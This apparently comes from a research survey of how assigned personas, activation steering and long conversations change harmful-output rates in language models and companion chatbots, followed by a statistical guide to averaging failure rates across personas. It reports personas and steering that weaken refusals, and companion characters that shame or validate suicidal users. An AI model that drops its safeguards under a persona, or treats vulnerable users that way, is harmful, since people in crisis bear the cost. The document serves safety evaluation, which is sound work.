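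With system prompts, the harmful output rate across ten personas averaged 21.5% on the DeepSeek model and 23.3% on QwQ, the two reasoning models. The averages reported for the other four models cover different personas, so a fair comparison requires averaging their published rates for the same ten. This gives 21.9% for Llama, 27.5% for Qwen3.5-9B, 28.5% for Gemma and 32.2% for Qwen3.5-27B. The reasoning models are at the low end of the range, but about level with Llama, a much smaller model.

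The reasoning models differ from the others in size, training and generation. They also received fewer requests, and the researchers sampled their answers with more randomness, so this comparison doesn't measure the benefit of reasoning itself. A better test would turn reasoning on and off in one model under the same personas.

The paper reports that the personas ranked in a broadly similar order on the reasoning models. On the DeepSeek model, it lists 21.5% for the careless persona and 6.3% for the organised and kind one, with an overall average of 17.9%. The figures for individual personas need care because they probably combine results from system prompts and example dialogues, as the overall average does.

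The models' written reasoning hints at how personas affect them. On the DeepSeek model, the careless persona's reasoning averaged about one more sentence justifying compliance than the default assistant's, while the agreeable persona's contained fewer. Reminders of safety rules and self-corrections appeared more often in QwQ's reasoning than in the DeepSeek model's. The DeepSeek model's reasoning was much longer, but the model wasn't clearly safer, so longer reasoning alone doesn't seem to protect a model. These counts come from matching keywords in sentences, and the researchers present them as exploratory.

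### Successive versions of a model

None of the studies discussed here runs the same personas on successive releases of one model line and measures harmful output, so they don't show whether a persona ranking measured on one release still applies to the next. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B are two sizes of one release and probably share much of their training. Their correlation of 0.96 shows that a ranking can hold across sizes, but it isn't evidence that rankings hold across versions.

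Llama shows why the effects of version and size are hard to separate. Reusens and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, which also differed in size, with 8, 3 and 70 billion parameters. The entropy of the assigned personality traits was 0.35, 0.42 and 0.27 respectively, with lower entropy meaning greater consistency. Consistency therefore got worse and then better in order of release, but improved steadily with size. Size is the simpler explanation, though three models are too few to rule out an effect of version.

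Comparing separate studies doesn't show whether persona effects hold across models and versions, because the studies differ in other ways too. *The Assistant Axis* used Gemma 2, and Li and colleagues used Gemma 3, but the two studies had different characters, requests and judges. The toxicity scores for ChatGPT date from March 2023, and the scoring service has changed since then. There is also little evidence on newer commercial models. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* covers GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, but only in their default mode, with no character assigned.

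Persona effects may carry over from one model release to the next, since the persona descriptions keep their meaning and broadly the same personas are riskier in models from three companies. But a new release often comes with new safety training, which could block some personas but not others.

A direct test across versions would be fairly easy for open models, because researchers can still download old releases. They would have to keep the model size, personas, requests and judge fixed. With 380 requests, the difference between two rates near 40% has a standard error of about 3.6 points if the errors are independent, so a change of less than about 7 points in a single persona would be hard to distinguish from chance. Giving both versions the same requests should reduce the standard error somewhat. The test is harder for commercial products, since companies can update companion apps without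 publishing a version number.

### System prompts, example dialogues and activation steering

Li and colleagues gave each persona to the model in three ways: with a system prompt alone, with a system prompt and five harmless example exchanges, and with activation steering. Steering changes the model's activations while the model processes text, and it needs no description of the character.

To steer a model towards a trait, they took 200 pairs of sentences in which one sentence expressed the trait strongly and the other expressed its opposite. They recorded the model's activations for each sentence, averaged the differences within the pairs and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction v for the trait. While the model answers, the method changes the activation h at eight layers:

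h ← h + α Σ dᵢvᵢ

The sum runs over the traits in the persona's profile that are not average. The sign dᵢ is +1 for a high trait and −1 for a low one. The strength α was 1 in the main experiment.

| Model | Default | System prompt, average | With examples, average | Steering, average | Steering, lowest to highest persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% | 8.7% to 81.8% |
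| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% | 9.5% to 11.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% | 1.3% to 44.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% to 5.2% |

Adding examples mostly preserved the order of the personas on Llama, where the rank correlation between prompts with and without examples was 0.85. The examples removed most of the harmful output on Llama and Gemma but little of it on the Qwen3.5 models. On Qwen3.5-9B, they raised the rate for the combined Dark Triad persona from 30.7% to 39.0%. QwQ is also in the Qwen family, but it responded more like Llama, and its average fell from 23.3% to 7.3%. Example dialogues that make a character safe on one model may therefore not do so on another.

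On Llama, the personas ranked differently for harmfulness under steering than under system prompts. The organised and kind persona, one of the safest with a system prompt, became the most harmful with steering. The careless persona's rate fell from 41.4% to 29.5%, and the anxious persona's from 31.3% to 8.7%. Across all the personas, the rank correlation between the two methods was −0.37. That is only weak evidence of a general reversal (p = 0.07), but the changes for these individual personas are far too large to be sampling error.

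A badly chosen steering strength, such as one that applied each persona more strongly than the system prompts did, is unlikely to explain the reversal. The researchers had another model rate the personality in Llama's answers to 50 everyday questions. Of the five strengths they tried, α = 1 matched the system prompts most closely. They also tested five personas at strengths from 0.25 to 2, and the organised and kind persona was never safer than the careless one.

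The researchers explain the result by comparing the persona directions with a direction in the model's activations that earlier work associated with refusing. On Llama, the direction for high conscientiousness points slightly away from the refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.16, and the direction for high neuroticism points slightly towards it, at 0.08. Steering towards conscientiousness would then make the model refuse less, even though describing a conscientious person in a system prompt gives a harmful output rate of 5.4%, close to the default of 3.3%.

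This can only be part of the explanation. If it were all of it, steering towards carelessness, the opposite of the conscientiousness direction, should make Llama refuse more often than the default. Instead, the harmful output rate rose from 3.3% to 29.5%. Nearly every steered persona on Llama was far less safe than the default, which suggests that disturbing the activations weakens refusals whichever trait is steered. Pushing the activations by the same amount in random directions would show how much of the increase comes from the disturbance alone.

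On Gemma, all 24 steered personas had rates within about a point of the default. Li and colleagues suggest that Gemma's safeguards resist this kind of persona. A simpler possibility is that a steering vector of length 1 was too weak to change Gemma's character. The researchers matched the steering strength to the system prompts only on Llama. They also report a rank correlation of 0.70 between Llama and Gemma under steering, but the rates in their tables give about 0.24, and the Gemma rates are so close together that their order means little.

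The reversal did appear on the DeepSeek reasoning model. At the standard steering strength, the organised and kind persona gave unsafe answers to 51.2% of requests and the careless one to 33.8%, based on 80 answers per persona. At four times that strength, the figures were 60.0% and 9.4%. QwQ showed no clear pattern. At least on some models, then, a persona's ranking under a system prompt is a poor guide to its effect under steering.

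Steering requires access to the model's internals, which people using a closed model through its API don't normally have, so the result matters mainly for open models and for companies that steer their own. A company that steered Llama to be more conscientious would be badly wrong to expect a safer assistant, however reasonable that expectation might seem.

### Long conversations

Most persona tests consist of a single question, but people talk to characters for longer. *Persistent Personas?*, published in December 2025, tested eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, on seven models. Six were open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron families, and the seventh was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

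The researchers first generated conversations of more than 100 rounds with each character. Some were interviews about the character's life and tastes, and others were ordinary tasks, such as planning a trip or finding a recipe. The researchers then cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full length, and placed each excerpt before the same test questions. This let them test how the model would answer a harmful question after a given amount of conversation, without generating a new long dialogue for every question.

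As conversations grew longer, models playing a character refused more harmful questions, and the initial gap between them and the default narrowed in both interviews and task conversations. A single-question test may therefore overstate a persona's effect late in a long conversation.

This is probably because the models gradually stop playing the persona. Their performances got worse over time when judged on knowledge, style and staying in role, and their answers to a personality questionnaire moved towards those of the model without a persona. Even the longest conversations fitted comfortably within each model's context window, so the models had not run out of room for the instructions.

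Fading is probably not the only reason refusals rose. Characters lasted better in interviews than in task conversations, yet refusals of harmful questions rose in both. In interviews, models also became more likely to refuse harmless questions. A return to default behaviour would not explain that, because the default refused fewer of them at the start. A long series of harmless exchanges may also encourage caution, much as five harmless examples did on Llama and Gemma in the other study. Repeating the persona prompt late in the conversation would help test this, because it should restore the effect if fading is the cause but not if the harmless exchanges are.

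The experiment also tests only long conversations in which the history is harmless and the harmful question arrives without warning. Gradually steering a character towards a harmful subject could keep the model in character or make the next harmful answer more likely. The main results also average over characters and models, so some characters could keep much of their effect while others lose it quickly.

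### Characters on a companion platform

The choice of character does not always make a large difference. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, from October 2026, compared three characters on the companion app Character.AI in conversations with simulated users in a suicidal crisis. At least five red flags appeared in 92.5% of conversations with the Therapist, 86.7% with the Bully and 85.0% with the Friend. Among general chatbots without an assigned character, the share ranged from 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 82.5% for Grok 4.3, with GPT-5.5 at 16.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 35.8%.

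In this test, a user's choice of product mattered far more than the choice among the three characters. The four general chatbots differed by up to 72.5 points, and the three characters by up to 7.5. The difference between the Therapist and the Friend could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 4 points with 120 conversations for each.

Average counts of red flags per conversation show differences that the cut-off at five hides:

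| Character | Red flags, user has suicidal thoughts | Red flags, user has a suicide plan |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist | 12.2 | 17.9 |
| Friend | 10.6 | 21.2 |
| Bully | 14.8 | 19.7 |

The Friend had the fewest red flags when the user had suicidal thoughts and the most when the user had a plan. The order of characters can therefore change with the user's situation, even on the same platform in the same month. The order also changes with the measure. Averaged over both stages, the Therapist had the fewest red flags of the three, but it was the most likely to reach five red flags.

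The character more clearly affected the kind of harm. With users who had suicidal thoughts, the Bully shamed them 4.6 times per conversation on average, and the Friend almost never did. With users who had a plan, the Friend validated harmful beliefs about twice as often as the Bully. A warm character can do harm by agreeing, which a test for hostility alone would miss.

A character's name doesn't reliably describe its behaviour. In one published exchange, the Therapist mocked a man who said he was tired of being a burden. Users create Character.AI's characters and can write a "therapist" however they like. The three characters' failure rates may be similar partly because the characters behaved more alike than their names suggest.

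Unlike most of the general chatbots, the characters also rarely referred users with suicidal thoughts to crisis help. Only 5.4% of these conversations with companion apps (the three characters and Replika) included a referral, compared with 82.9% for the general chatbots. A failure shared by every character could come from the platform's model, its training or its own instructions. GPT-5.4 alone judged all the conversations, and it could favour the style of GPT-5.5, which comes from the same company. But that would not explain why Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, or why Grok did almost as badly as the companion characters.

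## What an average failure rate over personas says and hides

An average failure rate over personas can predict how many unsafe answers a product will give if its weights match how people use the product. But it can't show whether every persona fails occasionally or a few fail constantly. It can also look more precise than it is, because a test with thousands of answers may cover only a couple of dozen personas.

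### The average as a weighted sum

If persona i has harmful output rate rᵢ, the average over n personas is

r̄ = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1. A panel mean gives every persona the weight 1/n, which is a choice, since a real product is unlikely to receive equally many harmful requests under each character. If each wᵢ is instead the share of harmful requests that persona i receives, then N × r̄ is the expected number of unsafe answers to N harmful requests. This holds however much the personas differ, so a company that only needs to forecast its total number of unsafe answers can rely on the average.

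The average failure rate can depend heavily on how the personas are weighted. On Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues measured failure rates of 2.7% for the agreeable persona, 3.7% for the organised and kind one and 41.4% for the careless one. With equal weights, the average is 15.9%. If the careless persona received 10% of harmful requests and the other two shared the rest equally, the average would be 7.0%. If it received 80%, the average would be 33.8%.

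The gap between the two kinds of average has a simple form:

Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ − (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ = n × Cov(w, r)

Here Cov(w, r) is the covariance between a persona's weight and its rate, with divisor n. The panel mean is too low if the riskier personas also receive more of the harmful requests. That seems likely on a platform with many characters, because people who want harmful answers have reason to look for characters that give them. Weights based on all conversations would not reflect this concentration of harmful requests.

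### Two intervals for the same mean

Li and colleagues report a mean failure rate of 17.3% for Llama over 24 personas, with a 95% interval of 16% to 18%. They calculated the interval from 576 test conditions, one for each combination of 24 personas, eight subject areas and three runs. The interval is wider if we treat the personas as a random sample from a larger population. The personas' rates have a standard deviation of 11.9 percentage points, so the standard error of the mean is 11.9/√24, or 2.4 points. With the usual multiplier for a sample of 24, the 95% interval is 12% to 22%.

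The table gives both intervals for all four models. The last two columns come from the published rates for each persona.

| Model | Panel mean | Published interval | Standard deviation between personas | Interval if personas are a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 16% to 18% | 11.9 points | 12% to 22% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6% | 30% to 33% | 15.6 points | 25% to 38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 24% to 27% | 13.1 points | 20% to 31% |
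| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 27% to 31% | 16.5 points | 22% to 36% |

The narrow interval is for the average over these particular personas, and the wide one is for the average over a population they might represent. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the broader set of similar questions, and points out that the two need different calculations.

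The published interval is only a rough estimate of the uncertainty, even for the average over this fixed panel of personas. It is calculated as if three nearly identical runs were separate evidence, which makes it too narrow. Treating the differences between personas as noise also makes it too wide, because those differences add no uncertainty to a fixed panel's average. The main remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of requests. With 380 requests, the resulting standard error is about 0.4 points if each persona fails on unrelated requests, and about 1.4 points if their failures overlap as much as possible.

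The wide interval, from 12% to 22%, has a different weakness because it shows the uncertainty that a random sample of this size would leave. Li and colleagues designed these personas to cover extremes rather than drawing them at random. The fifteen without low conscientiousness average only 11% on Llama, so a panel without careless characters would average below the whole interval. The interval therefore isn't an estimate of the average for the characters on a companion app.

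Neither interval describes individual personas. Only one of the 24 rates on Llama is between 16% and 18%, and only six are between 12% and 22%, so the intervals are little help to a developer who wants to predict the failure rate of a new character.

### Why more runs add little

Repeated runs reduce only the part of the uncertainty that comes from randomness in the answers. If σ_P² is the variance between personas, σ_R² is the variance between runs of one persona, n is the number of personas and R is the number of runs of each, the variance of the mean is

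σ_P²/n + σ_R²/(nR)

Li and colleagues report σ_P² = 0.0144 and σ_R² = 0.00018 for Llama. With 24 personas and one run, the standard error is 2.46 points. Infinitely many runs would reduce it to 2.45 points, while doubling the number of personas would reduce it to about 1.7.

The runs are this similar because the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour being tested and can make the differences between questions larger. He recommends asking each question several times at the normal temperature instead. In his example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, answering each question twice cuts the variance of the average by a third, and further repeats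 can cut it by at most two thirds in total.

Spreading the same number of answers over more personas helps much more. The Llama test used about 380 requests for each of 24 personas. If a tester instead gave 38 requests to each of 240 randomly chosen personas, drawing the requests separately for each persona, the standard error of the mean would fall from about 2.4 points to 0.9. However, each persona's own rate would be much less certain.

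### Clustered errors and multilevel models

Answers given under the same persona tend to resemble one another, so they carry less information about personas in general than the same number of unrelated answers would. Clustered standard errors allow for this. If s_ic is result i in cluster c, s̄ is the overall mean and N is the number of results, Miller's formula is

SE² = SE₀² + (1/N²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

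SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, which assumes that results are independent. The added term is large when results in the same cluster tend to be on the same side of the mean. If the results within each cluster are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation.

Miller takes this method from the social sciences and applies it to AI tests with related questions, such as several about the same passage. On DROP, a reading test, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44. In a persona test, each persona is a cluster. When every persona has the same number of results, the clustered standard error is almost exactly the standard deviation between personas divided by √n, which gives the 2.4 points for Llama. *evalci* (2026) provides a Python library that does this calculation.

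Clustering by persona still ignores the fact that all the personas answered the same requests. A multilevel model, also called a hierarchical model, can include both sources of variation. One version is

log[p_ij / (1 − p_ij)] = β + uᵢ + vⱼ

where p_ij is the chance of an unsafe answer to request j under persona i. The term uᵢ is higher for riskier personas and vⱼ is higher for requests that the model handles badly. The analysis treats each set of terms as draws from a distribution and estimates how wide that distribution is. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend models of this family for AI evaluation, partly because they show how much each source contributes to the variation in results.

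Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied this approach to AI agents and found a close parallel to the persona problem. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. The nine benchmarks that they took from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had between 33 and 307 tasks each but only two or three scaffolds. They measured how reliably a benchmark ranks the underlying models:

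reliability = σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MI²/n_I + σ_MA²/n_A + σ_e²/(n_I n_A))

Here σ_M² is the variance between models, σ_MI² and σ_MA² measure how much the models' relative performance changes across tasks and across scaffolds, and σ_e² is the remaining variance. The numbers of tasks and scaffolds are n_I and n_A. As n_I grows, the second and fourth terms in the denominator shrink toward zero, but σ_MA²/n_A stays the same. By their estimate, even infinitely many tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. If personas replace scaffolds, the same formula shows why thousands of extra requests can't make up for a small panel of personas when the worst personas differ between models.

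Comparisons between models can be more precise if every model plays the same personas. Gemma's panel mean is 2.7 points higher than that of Qwen3.5-27B. The standard error of this difference is 4.6 points if the two means are treated as coming from separate samples of personas. Miller recommends taking the difference on each item before averaging, and doing this for each persona reduces the standard error to 2.0 points. The 95% interval is −1.4 to 6.8 points, so the panel doesn't settle which model would be less safe over a larger population of similar personas. The gap of 14.3 points between Gemma and Llama is much clearer, with an interval of 9.0 to 19.6.

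### A rare dangerous persona

An invented example shows how badly an average can mislead when a few personas are dangerous. Suppose that 1% of the personas on a platform are dangerous and give unsafe answers to half of all harmful requests. The other 99% are ordinary and do so for one request in a thousand. With equal use, the average rate is

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.006

or 0.6%. The dangerous personas cause 0.005 of this 0.006, which is 83% of all failures before rounding. No persona on the platform has a rate anywhere near 0.6%.

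If every persona on a platform failed 0.6% of the time, the average would be the same, but the developer would have to improve the model's safeguards in general. On the uneven platform, removing one character in a hundred would prevent most of the failures. The median there is 0.1%, and it would stay at 0.1% even if the dangerous personas failed every time. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) prefers means because they pick up extreme behaviour that medians mask.

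The mean can only pick up the dangerous personas if the panel contains one. For a random panel of 25, the possible results are:

| Dangerous personas in the panel | Chance | Panel mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 0.1% |
| One | 19.6% | 2.1% |
| Two or more | 2.6% | 4.1% or more |

A panel of 25 personas has a 0.99²⁵, or 78%, chance of missing the group, in which case its mean is a sixth of the true average. Otherwise its mean is at least three and a half times the true average. The means of many such panels average out to the true value, but each one is far from it.

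In the most likely case, the panel has only ordinary personas, and an interval based on the spread between them does not show that the panel missed any others. If the test measures all the rates accurately, every rate is 0.1%, the standard deviation is zero, and the 95% interval runs from 0.1% to 0.1%. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true average only about 22% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem, for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. A panel of 25 personas provides only 25 data points about personas in general, even if each persona answers thousands of requests.

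A calculation based on counts works better. If a share q of personas is dangerous, a random panel of 25 contains none of them with probability (1 − q)²⁵. This probability is at least 5% for any q up to 11.3%, so if a panel contains no dangerous personas, we still can't rule out at the usual 95% level that one persona in nine is dangerous. If those personas failed half the time, the average rate could be as high as 5.7%.

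To have a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous persona when they make up 1% of the population, a tester needs enough personas n that

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, or 299 personas. If one persona in a thousand were dangerous, the tester would need 2,995. As a rule of thumb, the number is three divided by the share of dangerous personas.

Testers may find dangerous personas sooner by targeting villains and reckless characters than by choosing at random. But some of the riskiest personas in the work of Li and colleagues, such as the calm authority, sound harmless, so a targeted search could miss them. It also doesn't estimate the average, because it deliberately includes too many bad characters.

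The average can also change when users choose their own personas. Suppose people seeking harmful answers learn which personas give them, so that the dangerous 1% of personas receive 10% of harmful requests. The average failure rate then rises from 0.6% to 5.1%, even though the model and the personas are the same.

Li and colleagues' results for system prompts don't look like this example, since many of their personas have large effects.

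### Repeated use of the same persona

A customer who sets up a character usually keeps it for many requests. Suppose that each deployment on the platform has one randomly chosen persona and receives 100 harmful requests. If attempts are independent, a persona with rate r gives at least one unsafe answer with probability 1 − (1 − r)¹⁰⁰. For an ordinary persona this is 9.5%, and for a dangerous one it is practically 100%. Over all deployments, the chance is

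0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.095 ≈ 0.104

or about 10%. If every persona failed at the average rate of 0.6%, it would be 45%. Putting the average rate into the formula therefore overstates the share of deployments with a failure more than fourfold.

Both platforms would expect 5,990 unsafe answers across 10,000 deployments. On the uneven platform, about 1,040 deployments would have at least one, including the 100 dangerous deployments, which would have about 50 each. On the even platform, about 4,500 deployments would have at least one, and most of those would have only one or two.

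The difference always goes in this direction. For k requests, let

f(r) = 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

The second derivative of f is −k(k − 1)(1 − r)ᵏ⁻², which is never positive for rates between 0 and 1, so the curve bends downwards. It therefore never rises above its tangent at the average rate r̄:

f(r) ≤ f(r̄) + f′(r̄)(r − r̄)

Averaging both sides over personas removes the last term, because the differences r − r̄ average to zero. What remains is

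average of [1 − (1 − r)ᵏ] ≤ 1 − (1 − r̄)ᵏ

which is a case of Jensen's inequality. The two sides are equal only if k = 1 or all personas have the same rate. For two requests, the left side is 2r̄ − r̄² − Var(r), so it is lower than the right side by exactly the variance between personas.

Real persona rates show the same effect. Suppose each of the 24 personas on Llama receives ten harmful requests chosen independently at random. With the rates Li and colleagues measured, the chance of at least one unsafe answer averages 72% across the personas. Calculating the chance from the mean rate of 17.3% instead gives 85%.

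The inequality applies when the persona stays the same across requests. A user who switched to a new random character for every request would face the average rate each time, with a 45% chance of seeing a failure in 100 requests on the invented platform. Levi suggests treating correlated attempts as a smaller effective number of independent ones, which would further lower the chance of at least one failure.

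Repeated failures are more likely than the average suggests. On the invented platform, a deployment's first request fails 0.6% of the time. If it does, there is an 83% chance that the persona is dangerous, so the chance that the next request also fails is about 42%. On the even platform, that chance would still be 0.6%. An operator who sees one unsafe answer from a persona therefore has good reason to test that persona immediately.

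### The highest observed rate

Reporting the worst persona's rate alongside the average helps reveal what the average hides, but when each persona gets few trials, the highest observed rate tends to overestimate the highest true rate. Let r̂ⱼ be the observed rate of the persona whose true rate is highest. The highest observed rate in the panel is at least r̂ⱼ, and r̂ⱼ is correct on average, so the average value of the highest observed rate is at least the highest true rate. This average is usually higher than the true rate because chance can give another persona a higher observed rate than r̂ⱼ.

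This bias can be large. If 24 personas all had a true failure rate of 10% and each answered 20 requests, the highest observed rate would average about 25%. With 380 requests each, it would average about 13%. A company that picked the worst persona from the smaller test, changed that persona's prompt and tested it again would probably see a large improvement even if the change did nothing.

Partial pooling corrects for this by combining each persona's own result with what the whole panel shows about personas in general. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) describes it as a balance between information from individual units and information shared across groups. In the simplest version, persona i gives yᵢ unsafe answers to m requests, and the true rates follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The pooled estimate is

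(yᵢ + a) / (m + a + b)

This estimate is a weighted average of the persona's observed rate and the population mean a/(a + b). The observed rate has weight m/(m + a + b), so the fewer trials a persona has, the further its estimate moves towards the mean. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar model to limit the noise from tasks with few questions.

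For the rates on Llama, a + b is about 9. With 380 requests, the careless persona's estimated rate is 40.8%, close to its observed rate of 41.4%. If the same observed rate came from 20 requests, the estimate would be 33.9%. The three runs are nearly identical, so they should count as 380 trials here. Counting them as 1,140 would make the observed rates seem more certain than they are.

A single beta distribution is a poor choice when there are two very different groups of personas. The next table gives estimates for a persona on the invented platform after ten test requests. One column uses a beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the platform's true rates. The other uses the known rates and sizes of the two groups.

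| Unsafe answers in ten | Observed rate | Estimate from one beta distribution | Estimate from two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 20% | 17.6% | 45% |
| 5 | 50% | 43.9% | 50% |

A persona that gives one unsafe answer in ten is almost certainly an ordinary one that failed by chance, because ordinary personas are 99 times as common and a dangerous one would usually fail more often. A persona that gives two is probably dangerous, and partial pooling raises its estimated failure rate from the observed 20% to 45%. Partial pooling therefore doesn't always lower a high rate, and its results depend on the assumed distribution of failure rates. A real analysis would also have to estimate the groups from the data, which is hard if the panel contains few or no dangerous personas.

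Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, use a more flexible method that could handle such groups. They fit a mixture of up to four beta distributions, choosing the number with a standard statistical criterion. They tested the method on reasoning tasks with 80 recorded attempts each, using a few of those attempts to estimate long-run results. When they used five attempts per task to estimate results at 60, the average error on a large set of graduate-level science questions was 13.7 points with raw rates and 1.4 with the mixture.

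Part of that gain comes from avoiding a bias that follows from the inequality for repeated use. Observed rates are more spread out than true rates, so putting them into 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ underestimates the chance of at least one failure on average. On the invented platform, a test with ten requests per persona would record no failures for about 99% of ordinary personas. Predictions from those observed rates would suggest that 2% of deployments would have a failure over 100 requests, when the true figure is 10%.

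Tironi and colleagues also applied their method to differences between prompts, a problem closer to that of personas. From 300 observed answers on MMLU, a general knowledge test, they estimated how accuracy was distributed over different prompt templates. Their estimates were off by an average of 3.7 points, compared with 8.5 for a similar method that also used only the observed answers. But they measured correct answers, and a template changes a model's behaviour less than a villainous character does. Their model also leaves out the shared difficulty of questions, which would matter in a persona test that sends the same harmful requests to every character. When a test already has as many attempts as the target, they recommend calculating the result directly.

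A simpler way to estimate the worst persona's failure rate is to use half of the requests to find the persona with the highest rate and the other half to measure that persona's rate again. The second measurement has no selection bias, although the chosen persona may not truly be the worst.

None of these methods can correct for a dangerous persona that the panel left out. On the invented platform, the highest true failure rate in most panels of 25 is 0.1%, while the worst personas fail half the time. With the same effort, it is more effective to test many personas briefly and then retest the suspicious ones. A budget of 3,000 answers could cover 25 personas with 120 requests each or 300 personas with ten each. The larger panel has a 95% chance of including a dangerous persona, compared with 22% for the smaller one, and a dangerous persona would give at least two unsafe answers in ten 99%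 of the time. Ten requests would often miss a persona that fails only 5% of the time, so this approach is best for finding severe cases.

### What a report should state

A report on persona safety should give enough detail for readers to recalculate the average with their own weights. The table lists the main details to include, with the system prompt results for Llama as an example.

| Item | Example: Llama-3.1-8B |
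|---|---|
| Personas tested | 24, plus a default assistant |
| How the researchers chose them | By design, from personality traits set to extremes |
| Weights in the average | Equal |
| Default rate | 3.3% |
| Panel mean | 17.3% |
| Standard deviation between personas | 11.9 points |
| Median persona | 15.7% |
| 90th percentile | About 34% |
| Highest observed rate | 41.4% (careless) |
| Trials per persona | About 380 requests, with three nearly identical runs |
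| Interval for a random sample of personas | 12% to 22% |

The report should also list the rate for every persona on every model, since the worst personas often differ between models. Li and colleagues do this, so readers can calculate the missing rows for their panel. A mean and a standard deviation would not be enough, because very different sets of rates can share both.

How the researchers chose the panel of personas determines what readers can conclude from the results. If they drew it at random from a product's characters, they should name the product and the date, and say whether popular characters were more likely to be chosen. If they designed the panel to find weaknesses, the mean doesn't describe any natural population, and the rates for individual personas are more useful.

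Upper quantiles, such as the 90th or 95th percentile, describe the highest failure rates in a panel without depending entirely on one persona, but they also need large panels. The highest rate in a random panel of 24 has only a 71% chance of exceeding the population's 95th percentile, and raising that chance to 95% takes 59 personas. For a small panel, listing every rate is less misleading than reporting a percentile that depends on one or two of them.

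The report should give the number of unsafe answers as well as the percentage, and should count different requests separately from repeated runs. If ten randomly chosen requests produce no unsafe answers, the true rate could still be as high as 26% by the usual 95% limit. With 380 requests, that limit falls to about 0.8%.
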